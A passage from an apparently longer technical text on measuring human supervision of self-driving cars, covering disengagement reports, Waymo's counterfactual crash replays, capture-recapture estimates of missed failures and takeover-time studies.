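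The identity supports this reply if the catch rate and the precautionary rate stay the same between versions. Suppose they stay at 90% and 0.2 per 10,000 miles, and a new version halves failures from 2.0 to 1.0 per 10,000 miles. Reports then fall from 2.0 to 1.1, or by 45%, which is close to the true improvement of 50%. The comparison is most convincing when the same drivers test both versions on the same routes during the same weeks, without knowing which version they have, because their attention is then unlikely to differ much between versions.

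Comparing catch rates between software versions can still mislead if the new version fails in ways that are harder to see. A driver may catch nearly every sudden swerve but few cases of the car following slightly too closely. If the update removes the swerves and adds some close following, the catch rate drops even though the driver is just as attentive as before.

The engineer also needs enough events. If the fleet in the example drove 100,000 miles a year, it would have 20 reports in the first year and 10 in the second. If nothing had changed, each of the 30 reports would be equally likely to fall in either year. Thirty coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 10 about 10% of the time, so even a halving of the rate might be due to chance.

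Waymo's 2016 filing shows what an inside view can add. The company's overall rate fell by 75% in a year, from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles, and the filing separates two kinds of event:

| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Previous period | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a failure and alerted the driver | 0.64 | 0.07 | −89% |
| Driver took over and safety required it | 0.16 | 0.13 | −19% |

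Almost all of the improvement came from failures that the car announced with a sound and a visual signal. Drivers didn't have to notice these failures unaided, so a loss of attention probably doesn't explain the improvement. Engineers could take the 89% as real progress if the software's threshold for raising an alert had not changed.

Only the second row bears on unaided supervision, and it hardly changed. The rounded rates imply about 70 events in the first period and about 80 over the longer distance driven in 2016. With counts that small, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 10%. The headline figure of 75% doesn't show how little evidence there is about driver-initiated takeovers.

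Even outsiders can learn something from very large changes in a reported rate. Between that first period and 2020, Waymo's reported rate fell by a factor of 24. If the cars had not improved at all, the share of failures producing a report would have had to fall to about 4% or less. If drivers had not intervened in the other 96%, there would probably have been a conspicuous number of crashes. Unless Waymo greatly narrowed what it reported, much of the fall must have come from better cars. A 50% change doesn't support the same conclusion, because a modest shift in drivers, routes or reporting could produce it.

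### When the rate becomes a score

Companies had reasons to want a low rate, since the press ranked them by it and they advertised it themselves. Waymo (2019) published a chart of its rate and announced a 50% reduction for 2018, to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles. Two years later it argued that the figures had limited value for assessing its technology. Cruise considered the reports misleading, according to Crowe, but still publicised its average of one disengagement per 28,520 miles.

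Companies can improve their ranking by telling drivers to wait until they are sure before intervening, but drivers may then miss more failures. In year one of the example, the fleet had 2.0 failures per 10,000 miles. If managers had given this instruction, precautionary interventions might have fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, and the catch rate from 90% to 80% because some drivers waited too long. Reports would then have dropped from 2.0 to 1.7, improving the public score by 15%, while missed failures would have doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. The company would have received credit for the drop in reports immediately, but the additional missed failures might have gone unnoticed until there was a crash.

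Even without an explicit order from managers, drivers may hesitate for an extra second before taking over if they have to justify every takeover in a meeting or know that the company is about to publish its annual figure. Templeton warned against making drivers afraid to intervene "because of some government report".

The incentive alone doesn't prove that any company discouraged its drivers from taking control, and Waymo described the opposite policy in its 2016 filing. It told drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, including for comfort, and wrote that "our objective is not to minimize disengagements". Its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, but it reported only 124 of these events. When drivers had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done to help judge which takeovers mattered for safety.

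Templeton called this method "probably the right approach", because drivers can be as cautious as they like without hurting the company's score. The method works only if managers don't use the unfiltered count to judge individual drivers. The company could also improve its score by using a more optimistic simulation, which would classify more takeovers as unnecessary.

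## Estimating the failures nobody caught

Waymo judges takeovers using counterfactual simulation, which replays a takeover without the person's intervention. This can identify the failures that people caught, but calculating a catch rate also requires data on the failures they missed. To get that data, an analyst can count the crashes that happened despite supervision, look for failures with a detector that doesn't depend on the supervisor, or estimate the total number of failures from the overlap between two detectors.

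### Replaying a takeover without the person

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo replays takeovers. Engineers take the software version that was driving at the time and give it the sensor recordings and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. The software then drives a simulated car for the next few seconds. Waymo then checks whether the simulated car's path overlaps the recorded path of another road user.

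An overlap in the replay doesn't prove that the vehicles would have collided. Suppose the car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed. In the replay the car slows down, and the vehicle behind drives into it because it follows its recorded path, on which it never had to brake. Waymo therefore replaces that path with a model of how a human driver would react, braking or swerving after a realistic delay. If the two vehicles still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact.

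This second step can remove contacts but can't add any, because Waymo uses the model only when the paths overlap. For example, a safety driver might take over and sound the horn, making a car backing out of a driveway stop. In the replay the car still stops, even though nobody sounds a horn, so the takeover looks unnecessary.

The result of a replay can depend on assumptions about how other people would act. In one of Waymo's replays, a car was coming the wrong way down the lane late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. If it had assumed a more alert driver, the replay might have ended without contact.

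Waymo's models also give a single response to each situation, though Schwall and colleagues suggest that probabilities might be an improvement. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) does this by giving each scenario a collision probability between 0 and 1. If ten takeovers each prevented a 30% chance of a collision, a model of one typical driver might predict no collisions, while the probabilities add up to three expected collisions.

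Nobody can check a replay against what would have happened, because each drive happens only once. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is limited to roughly the first second after the car's action changes, since other drivers need about that long to react. After that, a replay depends more and more on modelled behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues tested world models, a newer kind of simulator that learns from recorded driving and generates video of what might happen next. They ran each scene twice in a conventional simulator, changing the car's actions the second time, and compared the second run with the world models' predictions. The predictions often left out events that should have stayed the same, such as another car emerging from a side street. The models were given only the moments before the change, so they produced a plausible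 future that needn't match what happened in that episode.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two existing models by having them continue 100 videos of real accidents from half a second before the impact. One model generated a collision in 9 cases and the other in 12. Such models learn from recordings that nearly always end safely, partly because drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts in time. A model also trained on accident videos generated a collision in 86 of the 100 cases, but in only 8% of uneventful clips from the same collection.

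A company that replayed its takeovers with one of the older world models would probably classify most of the necessary ones as precautionary. The better its safety drivers had been at preventing crashes in the training data, the less necessary their takeovers would look. Waymo's 2020 results didn't come from models of this kind.

### Google's 13 contacts and Waymo's 47

Google was already using replays in its first disengagement report, filed in 2015. Fortune (2016) reported that the company's cars had been in 17 accidents and that Google had been at fault in none of them. But drivers had taken over 69 times for safety, and Google concluded from the replays that in 13 of those cases the car would otherwise have touched another object. By that narrow standard, 19% of the takeovers were needed. No record of takeovers, including this one, is enough on its own to calculate a catch rate.

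Schwall and colleagues published both the contacts that Waymo's cars had and those that safety drivers had apparently prevented. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The paper lists 47 contacts, including 18 that happened and 29 that a replay predicted would have happened without a takeover.

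Dividing 29 by 47 gives 62%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 74%. The paper's details show that this isn't a catch rate, though it resembles one because every contact in the list either happened or was prevented by somebody taking over.

Waymo counted two real contacts among the 29 simulated ones, using their simulated outcomes. In both, the safety driver took over but the car still hit something or was hit, and the replay suggested that the contact would have been moderately worse without the takeover. If a catch means intervening in time to prevent contact, both are misses, and the share caught falls to 27 out of 47, or 57%.

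Most of the other 18 contacts provide little evidence about the safety drivers. In 14 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which a driver waiting at a red light, for example, can do little to prevent. Eight of the 14 happened while the Waymo car was stopped or slowing gently for traffic or a signal, and one of those eight happened with no safety driver on board.

The paper's event table makes it possible to recalculate the share without these contacts:

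| Contacts included | Happened | Simulated | Simulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, as Waymo sorted them | 18 | 29 | 62% |
| All, with the two late takeovers counted as real contacts | 20 | 27 | 57% |
| Without the driverless collision | 17 | 29 | 63% |
| Without any in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind | 4 | 28 | 88% |
| Only those severe enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle | 3 | 5 | 63% |

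Leaving out one type of collision raises the share from 62% to 88%, with an interval of 72% to 95%. If both late takeovers are among the remaining 32 contacts, the share could be as low as 81%. None of these versions is obviously right.

The type of collision is only a rough guide to whether a supervisor could have prevented it. In one simulated collision, the software braked almost to a stop in the middle of a left turn, and the vehicle behind hit the car at an estimated 16 miles per hour. A safety driver who kept the car moving could prevent that, so some rear-end collisions belong in a catch rate.

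A fairer method would judge, for each contact, whether a competent driver could have avoided it. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping applies a similar test using simulated "competent and careful" drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the regulation's two driver models on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in. They removed the human driver's braking, kept the other vehicle on its recorded path and simulated each model's braking instead. One model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and it crashed in three cases where they had avoided a collision. The other model braked much earlier than the human drivers.

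An analyst who used the late-braking model would excuse supervisors for some failures that real drivers can handle, while one who used the early-braking model would blame them for not reacting sooner than most people would. Bärgman, Åkerberg Boda and Dozza had the same problem when they simulated the benefits of collision warnings in 34 real crashes. The share of crashes avoided differed greatly between conceptually different driver models.

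Minor contacts also dominate Waymo's list. Waymo expected no injury in 30 of the 47 contacts, and the list includes a pedestrian or cyclist bumping into a stationary car. Only eight contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag, and five of those were simulated. With so few events, the interval for the simulated share runs from 31% to 86%, which is too wide to tell readers almost anything about serious crashes.

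The largest gap is that the list omits failures that didn't lead to a contact. If a safety driver looks away while the car runs a red light at an empty junction, the driver has missed a serious failure that the list doesn't record. Successful takeovers are missing too. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements, which in their paper include every exit from autonomous mode. If that percentage applies to these miles, 29 simulated contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements. Most were probably routine, but some must have corrected real mistakes that happened not to threaten anyone.

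So the 62% covers a small and unusual group of events, and the safety drivers were unusual too. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. Even a correct catch rate for these drivers wouldn't apply to ordinary owners of partly automated cars.

### Detectors that don't depend on the supervisor

To find missed failures that ended harmlessly, an analyst needs a detector that works whether or not the supervisor noticed the failure. It could be a log of hard braking, like the one California now requires, or a team of reviewers watching video. It could also be a third party's camera, such as those on school buses in Austin, which recorded driverless cars illegally passing the buses.

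Studies of ordinary driving often combine several ways of detecting events. In *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, analysts reviewed the video when sensors recorded a large change in the car's speed or position, when a system such as anti-lock braking activated, when the driver pressed a button, or when they spotted an event themselves. Anyone using this method to measure supervision would have to exclude events flagged only by the button, because a driver who doesn't notice a failure won't press it.

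Sensors can cover every mile cheaply, but most of what they flag is harmless. In *VZCrash*, Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues (2026) collected 735,000 harsh-driving events from a fleet of about 123,000 vehicles in 48 hours and confirmed 143 crashes, about one in every 5,100 events. A simple rule that flagged the strongest jolts produced 780 false alarms while finding 108 of the crashes. A neural network trained on a large set of earlier crashes produced only 10 false alarms while finding the same number.

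The true number of crashes may have been higher than 143. People reviewed only the 1,000 events that the researchers' models had scored as most likely to be crashes, so the count missed any crash that all the models scored low. This is the same verification bias that affects biopsies. The 108 crashes found were 76% of those the models had helped to identify, but they could be a smaller share of all crashes.

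A jolt is also a poor sign of many driving failures, since a car that drifts into a cycle lane or rolls through a stop sign may do so smoothly. Video reviewers can recognise these mistakes, but at an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 6.1 million miles would take about 244,000 hours to watch at normal speed. A camera run by outsiders costs the company nothing and gives it no chance to influence the result, but it covers only one place or one kind of mistake.

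No detector finds every failure, so its list is incomplete too, but it can still be used to test the supervisor. If reviewers find 50 failures and the supervisor had caught 40 of them, the supervisor's catch rate on that list is 80%.

### Estimating the total from an overlap

Capture-recapture extends this result to the failures that neither detector found. Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, trace it to the 1890s, when the Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen estimated the number of plaice in a fjord. Quality inspectors have a version too. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how to estimate defects from the number that only one inspector found, the number that only the other found and the number that both found. The basic formula is:

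estimated total = (found by first detector × found by second detector) ÷ found by both

Suppose that a supervisor caught 60 failures, video reviewers found 50 in the same driving, and 40 were on both lists. The supervisor therefore caught 40 of the reviewers' 50 failures, or 80%. If those 50 are typical, the supervisor caught 80% of all the failures, and the estimated total is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. The two lists contain 70 different failures, which leaves about five that neither the supervisor nor the reviewers found.

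*Hepatitis A surveillance* uses this method, with a correction for small samples, to estimate what share of infections each of two reporting systems detected. For the supervisor, the corrected method gives a 95% interval of 69 to 81 failures in total, or a catch rate between 74% and 87%.

Gjertsen and colleagues compared the method with a fuller count. Norway's labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths from accidents at work, the mortality register had recorded 141, and 98 were in both, which gives an estimate of 246. When the researchers combined four registers, they also found 246 deaths. The exact match was partly luck, since another pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and some deaths may have been missing from all four. But the estimate of 246 was far closer to the combined total than the inspectorate's count of 171.

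*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists several conditions that the formula requires. Both detectors must cover the same population, which here means the same stretches of driving. The analyst must also be able to match entries between the two lists. If 5 of the 40 shared failures look like separate events because the clocks are out of sync, the overlap drops to 35, the estimated total rises to 86, and the catch rate falls to 70%.

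The detectors must also work independently, and each failure must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Both conditions will often fail in driving. Reviewers who can see the takeover log will look harder at the moments it records, and a driver who takes over by braking sharply may trigger the hard-braking detector. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists, so the supervisor appears to catch a larger share of failures than they do.

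Independence can fail even if the detectors never influence each other, because some failures are hard for both to see. Suppose that there were really 100 failures, 40 of them conspicuous and 60 subtle:

| | Failures | Caught by supervisor | Found by reviewers | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 40 | 35 | 35 |
| Subtle | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The bottom row has the same 60, 50 and 40 as before, so the formula again gives 75 failures and a catch rate of 80%. The true catch rate is 60%, since 30 subtle failures escaped both detectors rather than the five the formula implies. The formula overestimates the catch rate because conspicuous failures are overrepresented in the reviewers' list, and the supervisor is good at catching those.

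Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* warns that severe cases are more likely to be reported, and that a positive link between two lists makes reporting look more complete than it is. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example of how even a modest link can matter. The second of three detectors finds 60% of the cases that the first has found and 50% of the others. Together the three miss 12.5% of all cases, but an estimate that treats the first two as independent puts the figure below 5%.

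If the analyst can tell conspicuous failures from subtle ones, they can solve the problem in the table by estimating each group separately. The conspicuous group gives 40 × 35 ÷ 35 = 40 failures and the subtle group gives 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60, for the correct total of 100. In practice, the estimate for the subtle group would be much less certain because it depends on an overlap of only five failures.

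A third detector helps check whether the first two are linked. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason. For a safety driver, a useful third source would have different blind spots from the first two. A roadside camera, for example, could see something the car's own cameras can't. A second team watching the same video would probably miss many of the same failures as the first.

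Random sampling can remove the link between where the supervisor noticed something and where the reviewers look. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that the two-list formula is valid if one list comes from a random sample chosen without regard to the other. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after the first detector has finished, so that the sample can't affect what the detector finds. For a test fleet, this means choosing stretches of video at random after the shift and not telling the reviewers where the takeovers were.

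Doerfler and colleagues also give a simpler estimate for this design. Suppose the supervisor caught 60 failures in a year, and reviewers watched a random fifth of the driving and found three that the supervisor had missed. Multiplying the three by five gives an estimate of 15 missed failures, for a total of 75 and a catch rate of 80%. But three is a small count, with Poisson limits of 0.6 and 8.8, so the number of missed failures could be anywhere from 3 to 44, and the catch rate from 58% to 95%.

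This estimate still assumes that the reviewers recognise every failure in their sample. If the software misjudges a cyclist's speed and the cyclist happens to turn away, the video may show nothing unusual. Sampling more video won't reveal a failure like that, but a tester who plants one knows it is there and can check whether the reviewers catch it.

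## Timing a takeover and judging its quality

A supervisor catches a failure only by intervening in time, so calculating a catch rate requires knowing how much time the supervisor had and how they used it. California's old disengagement reports gave at most a reaction time. In a takeover experiment, the researchers decide when the problem starts and how long the driver has, so they can measure how quickly and how well the driver responds.

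### How a takeover experiment works

Most takeover experiments use a driving simulator. The simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else, such as reading or playing a game. The car issues a takeover request at a moment the researchers have chosen. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the car reaches something it can't handle.

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The participants worked on a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. After an average of about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident blocking the right-hand lane. At the same moment, the car sounded a tone and showed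 an icon. Half of the participants had 5 seconds (about 167 metres) before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and the other half had 7 seconds (about 233 metres).

Timing starts at the tone, but researchers have to decide when it stops. Gold and colleagues recorded when each driver looked up, touched the wheel and first steered or braked on purpose. They counted an input as deliberate if it turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, and many later studies copied these thresholds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the first deliberate input. Other researchers stop timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel, so the same takeover can have two different times.

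A driver's first input doesn't mean the car is under control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* therefore separates the time drivers take to react from the time they then need to control the car. Its 30 participants took an average of 3.12 seconds to react. Their reaction times didn't depend significantly on how closely they were following the vehicle ahead or how that vehicle changed speed, but both factors affected the time they needed to control the car.

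### Measuring how close the car came to a crash

The usual measure of danger is time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind another car travelling at 14. The gap is closing at 6 metres per second, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. Researchers often report the lowest time to collision during a takeover, since a very low value means the cars nearly collided.

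The formula assumes both cars keep their current speeds, so time to collision can fall even when the driver is already braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If the driver in the example brakes steadily at 1 m/s², the gap stops closing after 6 seconds, with 12 metres to spare. Time to collision still drops from 5.0 to 4.9 seconds over about the first second, because the driver has barely slowed.

A high minimum doesn't always mean a good takeover either. Liang and colleagues cite the objection that drivers often achieve one by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and can endanger the vehicle behind. A crash is a less ambiguous outcome, but whether one happens depends partly on where researchers place the other vehicles.

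### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Gold and colleagues compared their participants with a second group, who drove the same route manually and had no warning tone. They also measured how hard each driver braked or swerved, using the highest acceleration in any direction:

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
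| Average peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The drivers with less time reacted about a second sooner, but three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder to check the blind spot. This caused no collisions because the researchers had left the middle lane empty. The Mountain View safety driver made a similar quick lane change, but there was a motorcycle in the lane.

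The evidence that automation made the manoeuvres rougher is stronger than the evidence that the shorter budget did. Peak acceleration was two to three times as high after automated driving as in manual driving, and both differences were statistically significant. The difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups was not significant, which isn't surprising with only 15 and 13 drivers in the analysis. But *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites another experiment with the same pattern, in which drivers reacted fastest with a 3-second budget and most safely with 7 seconds.

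Drivers who have no reason to hurry can take much longer. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with no hazard ahead. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time.

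That driver might have been much quicker in an emergency. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. With time to spare, people check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A company that rewards short takeover times may discourage drivers from doing this.

### What an average conceals

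Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
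| Receiving a takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |

A few drivers usually need far longer than the rest to take over, and they are the most likely to crash, so a 5-second budget may be too short for them even though the mean is 2.72 seconds. Suppose two groups of 100 drivers each have a 7-second budget. Everyone in the first group needs 3 seconds. In the second group, 95 drivers need 2.5 seconds and five need 12.5. Both groups average 3 seconds, but five drivers in the second group run out of time.

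Zhang and colleagues point out that studies left drivers who never responded out of their averages, so the published average may not include these five. The second group would then average 2.5 seconds and look better than the first, although it is the only one with crashes.

Many of the studies also had only about 20 participants, and a random sample of that size has an 82% chance of including nobody from the slowest 1% of drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions with longer mean times, so the mean gives some indication of how long slow drivers take. But they concluded that their analysis could not determine what time budget is safe, because an accident may involve someone as unusual as a driver who has fallen asleep.

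Practice also makes the averages look better. Most of the studies tested the same people in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), the request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds after automated driving began. Participants would soon learn to expect a request within a minute, unlike an owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months.

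Professional safety drivers reacted much faster than most participants in simulators. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found mean reaction times of 0.83 seconds for Google and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz in California's first disengagement reports. These drivers were already supposed to be watching the road, so their task differed from that of the simulator participants. Some of their responses were still slow. The standard deviation for Mercedes-Benz was 0.90 seconds, larger than the mean, and since reaction times can't be negative, at least one must have been more than twice the average.

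Dixit and colleagues also found that reactions slowed as each company accumulated miles, which they attributed to growing trust in the cars. The slowdown is consistent with automation complacency, but accumulated miles explained less than 3% of the variation in reaction times at either company. Changes in the routes or the types of failure could also have slowed reactions.

### When no alarm starts the clock

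All of these times begin with an alert or with an event the researchers chose. When a failure on the road is silent, an analyst has to decide when the problem started. Suppose a car's software fails to register stopped traffic 8 seconds before the car would hit it. A careful driver would start braking 5 seconds before impact, but this driver starts 3 seconds before. The takeover took 5 seconds if the clock starts at the software's error, or 2 seconds if it starts when a careful driver would have braked. Either starting point is defensible, but times measured from different starting points shouldn't be averaged together.

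The manual drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment show how awkward it can be to time a reaction, even in a simulator. These drivers heard no tone, so the researchers timed their reactions from the moment the vehicle ahead swerved. One of the five drivers analysed in the 5-second condition acted 3.7 seconds before that, perhaps after spotting the accident early, and so had a negative reaction time. The average reaction time was 0.24 seconds with this driver included and 1.23 seconds without.

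Gold and colleagues excluded four participants from the automated group because eye tracking showed that the accident had already caught their attention. This makes sense in a study of how people respond to an alarm. But those four would be especially relevant to a study of supervision, because they may have noticed the danger unaided.

Researchers disagree about how much an alert shortens takeovers. Zhang and colleagues estimate a reduction of about half a second, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer paper covering 51 studies, associates alerts with 65% shorter takeover times. The estimates may differ partly because, without an alert, the measured takeover time depends on which event researchers start timing from.

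It's often easier to say when a silent failure becomes too late to fix than when it began. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car steered towards a motorcycle in every automated trial without warning the driver. The researchers could check whether each participant prevented the collision, and they didn't have to determine when the failure began. But they had told participants that the system might cause collisions, and it failed every time, so the results can't show how well people catch a failure they don't expect.

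Some warnings come so late that the driver has to notice the problem unaided. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lane. On average, one car requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even Google's trained drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to respond to an alert.

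A driver's input doesn't prove that they noticed a failure. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined seconds in which lane-keeping systems on production cars gave no warning. Drivers appeared to respond four to five times as much after these seconds as after comparison seconds, but most of the difference came from drivers who were already steering through a turn. Counting every firm movement of the wheel as a response to a failure would have credited these drivers with noticing failures when they were just driving round a bend.

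### Takeovers on real roads

*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) points out that drivers start most real-world takeovers themselves, although most studies concern takeovers that the system requests. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) help fill this gap with a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The cars had Level 2 systems, so the drivers were responsible for watching the road throughout.

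The recordings come from cars with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about a third of the clips openpilot was driving, and in the rest it recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. Each clip runs from 10 seconds before the system switched off to 10 seconds after. It combines road video with data on the car's speed, the pedals, the steering and the vehicle ahead.

The raw count of these takeovers is a poor measure of failures, because most of them probably had nothing to do with one. In 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes, or stopping for a traffic light or sign. Wang and Zhou used software to flag these manoeuvres, then had people review the clips. They kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or kept following another vehicle. A second, blind labelling of 325 clips agreed with the first only 79% of the time, so some of the sorting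 was a matter of judgement.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and the system often switches off because the driver pressed the brake. The finding matters more for reading logs, because the recorded moment of disengagement usually falls just after the driver's first action and doesn't show when the driver noticed a problem.

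Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

The 78.5% is less alarming than it sounds. If a car closes on another at a steady speed, time to collision falls by one second every second, so the lowest value will usually come after the switch-off unless somebody has already braked hard enough to reverse the trend. The typical driver had only just touched the brake or the wheel at that point. The percentage also doesn't show how much the margin narrowed. Across all takeovers with a usable measurement, the median minimum fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds, still well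 above Wang and Zhou's danger threshold of 2.5 seconds.

Still, a reviewer who judges a takeover at the moment of disengagement will often judge it too early. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the closing cases were resolved within five seconds, meaning the car had stopped closing or time to collision had returned to its earlier level. They observed this in only 1,021 of the 2,031 cases. In 772 others, the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead first, and the estimate assumes these cases would have turned out like the rest.

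Some takeovers came much closer to a crash. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 cases with signs of danger, such as a very short time to collision or violent braking. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching the vehicle ahead. Time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of those 323 cases, and the car braked harder than 5 m/s² in 17%.

In 97 of the 323 cases, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or didn't match the data. These may be silent failures that a driver caught, but the recordings don't show whether the car's own driving system made the same mistake.

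### Comparing the car with a human driver

Wang and Zhou also wanted to know whether drivers take over when the system approaches another vehicle differently from how a person would. To find out, they needed a model of human braking. They fitted one to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^(−0.22) × looming

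Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, or one divided by the time to collision. The model uses speed in metres per second and the gap in metres, and it reacts after a delay of about a third of a second. In the earlier example, with a speed of 20 metres per second, a gap of 30 metres and looming of 0.2 per second, the model brakes at about 2.8 m/s². Doubling the looming while the speed and gap stay the same doubles the braking.

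Wang and Zhou tested the model on drivers whose data they hadn't used to fit it. Its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres when they gave it the actual movements of the vehicle ahead, and 1.84 metres when it had to predict them.

To compare the system with this model, the researchers go back one second from a given moment and put the model in control, starting at the same speed and distance. The vehicle ahead moves exactly as it did in the recording. They then compare the looming at the end of that second with the looming in the recording.

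If the assisted car in the example doesn't brake, the gap shrinks to 24 metres and looming rises to 0.25. If the model instead slows the car enough to leave a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 4 metres per second, looming is 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the assisted car's "excess looming". Most differences in the data were far smaller, with a median of 0.0036.

Each 0.01 increase in excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds that the driver would take over in the next quarter of a second, after adjusting for closing speed, looming itself and several other factors. This suggests that drivers take over partly because the system brakes later than they would.

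But adding excess looming only slightly improved the prediction of takeovers. Given a quarter-second that ended in a takeover and one that didn't, the simpler model ranked the first as riskier 75.6% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the fuller model. The standard of comparison is also unusual because it describes how people brake just after deciding to take over, when they may brake harder than in ordinary traffic.

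The fuller model might help find missed failures. Wang and Zhou tested it as an alarm, and at one setting it flagged 148 of 308 takeovers in advance. It also flagged 67 of 1,268 similar approaches in which the system stayed on. They counted these 67 as false alarms, but some could be moments when the driver should have intervened and didn't. A blind review of the video would be a reasonable way to check.

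### Which drivers and events the recordings include

Like a disengagement log, the dataset omits failures during which the system stayed on, so it can't provide a catch rate. The 1,268 comparison approaches don't solve this, because Wang and Zhou selected them to resemble the takeovers and didn't check them for failures. The dataset also can't provide takeovers per mile, because it doesn't record all the driving between takeovers.

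The drivers aren't a random sample. Apart from the recordings Wang and Zhou's team made around Tampa, Florida, the clips come from people who chose to record and share their drives. They may know more than most owners about what these systems get wrong, which could make them better supervisors, or they may trust the technology more. Just five drivers accounted for 75 of the 308 takeovers in the main looming analysis, although the link with excess looming remained when Wang and Zhou left them out.

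Necessary takeovers are also still mixed with precautionary ones. The released clips show the road but not the driver, so a driver who saw the danger early and waited to see whether the car would brake can look exactly like one who glanced up just in time.

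## Measuring attention during long uneventful supervision

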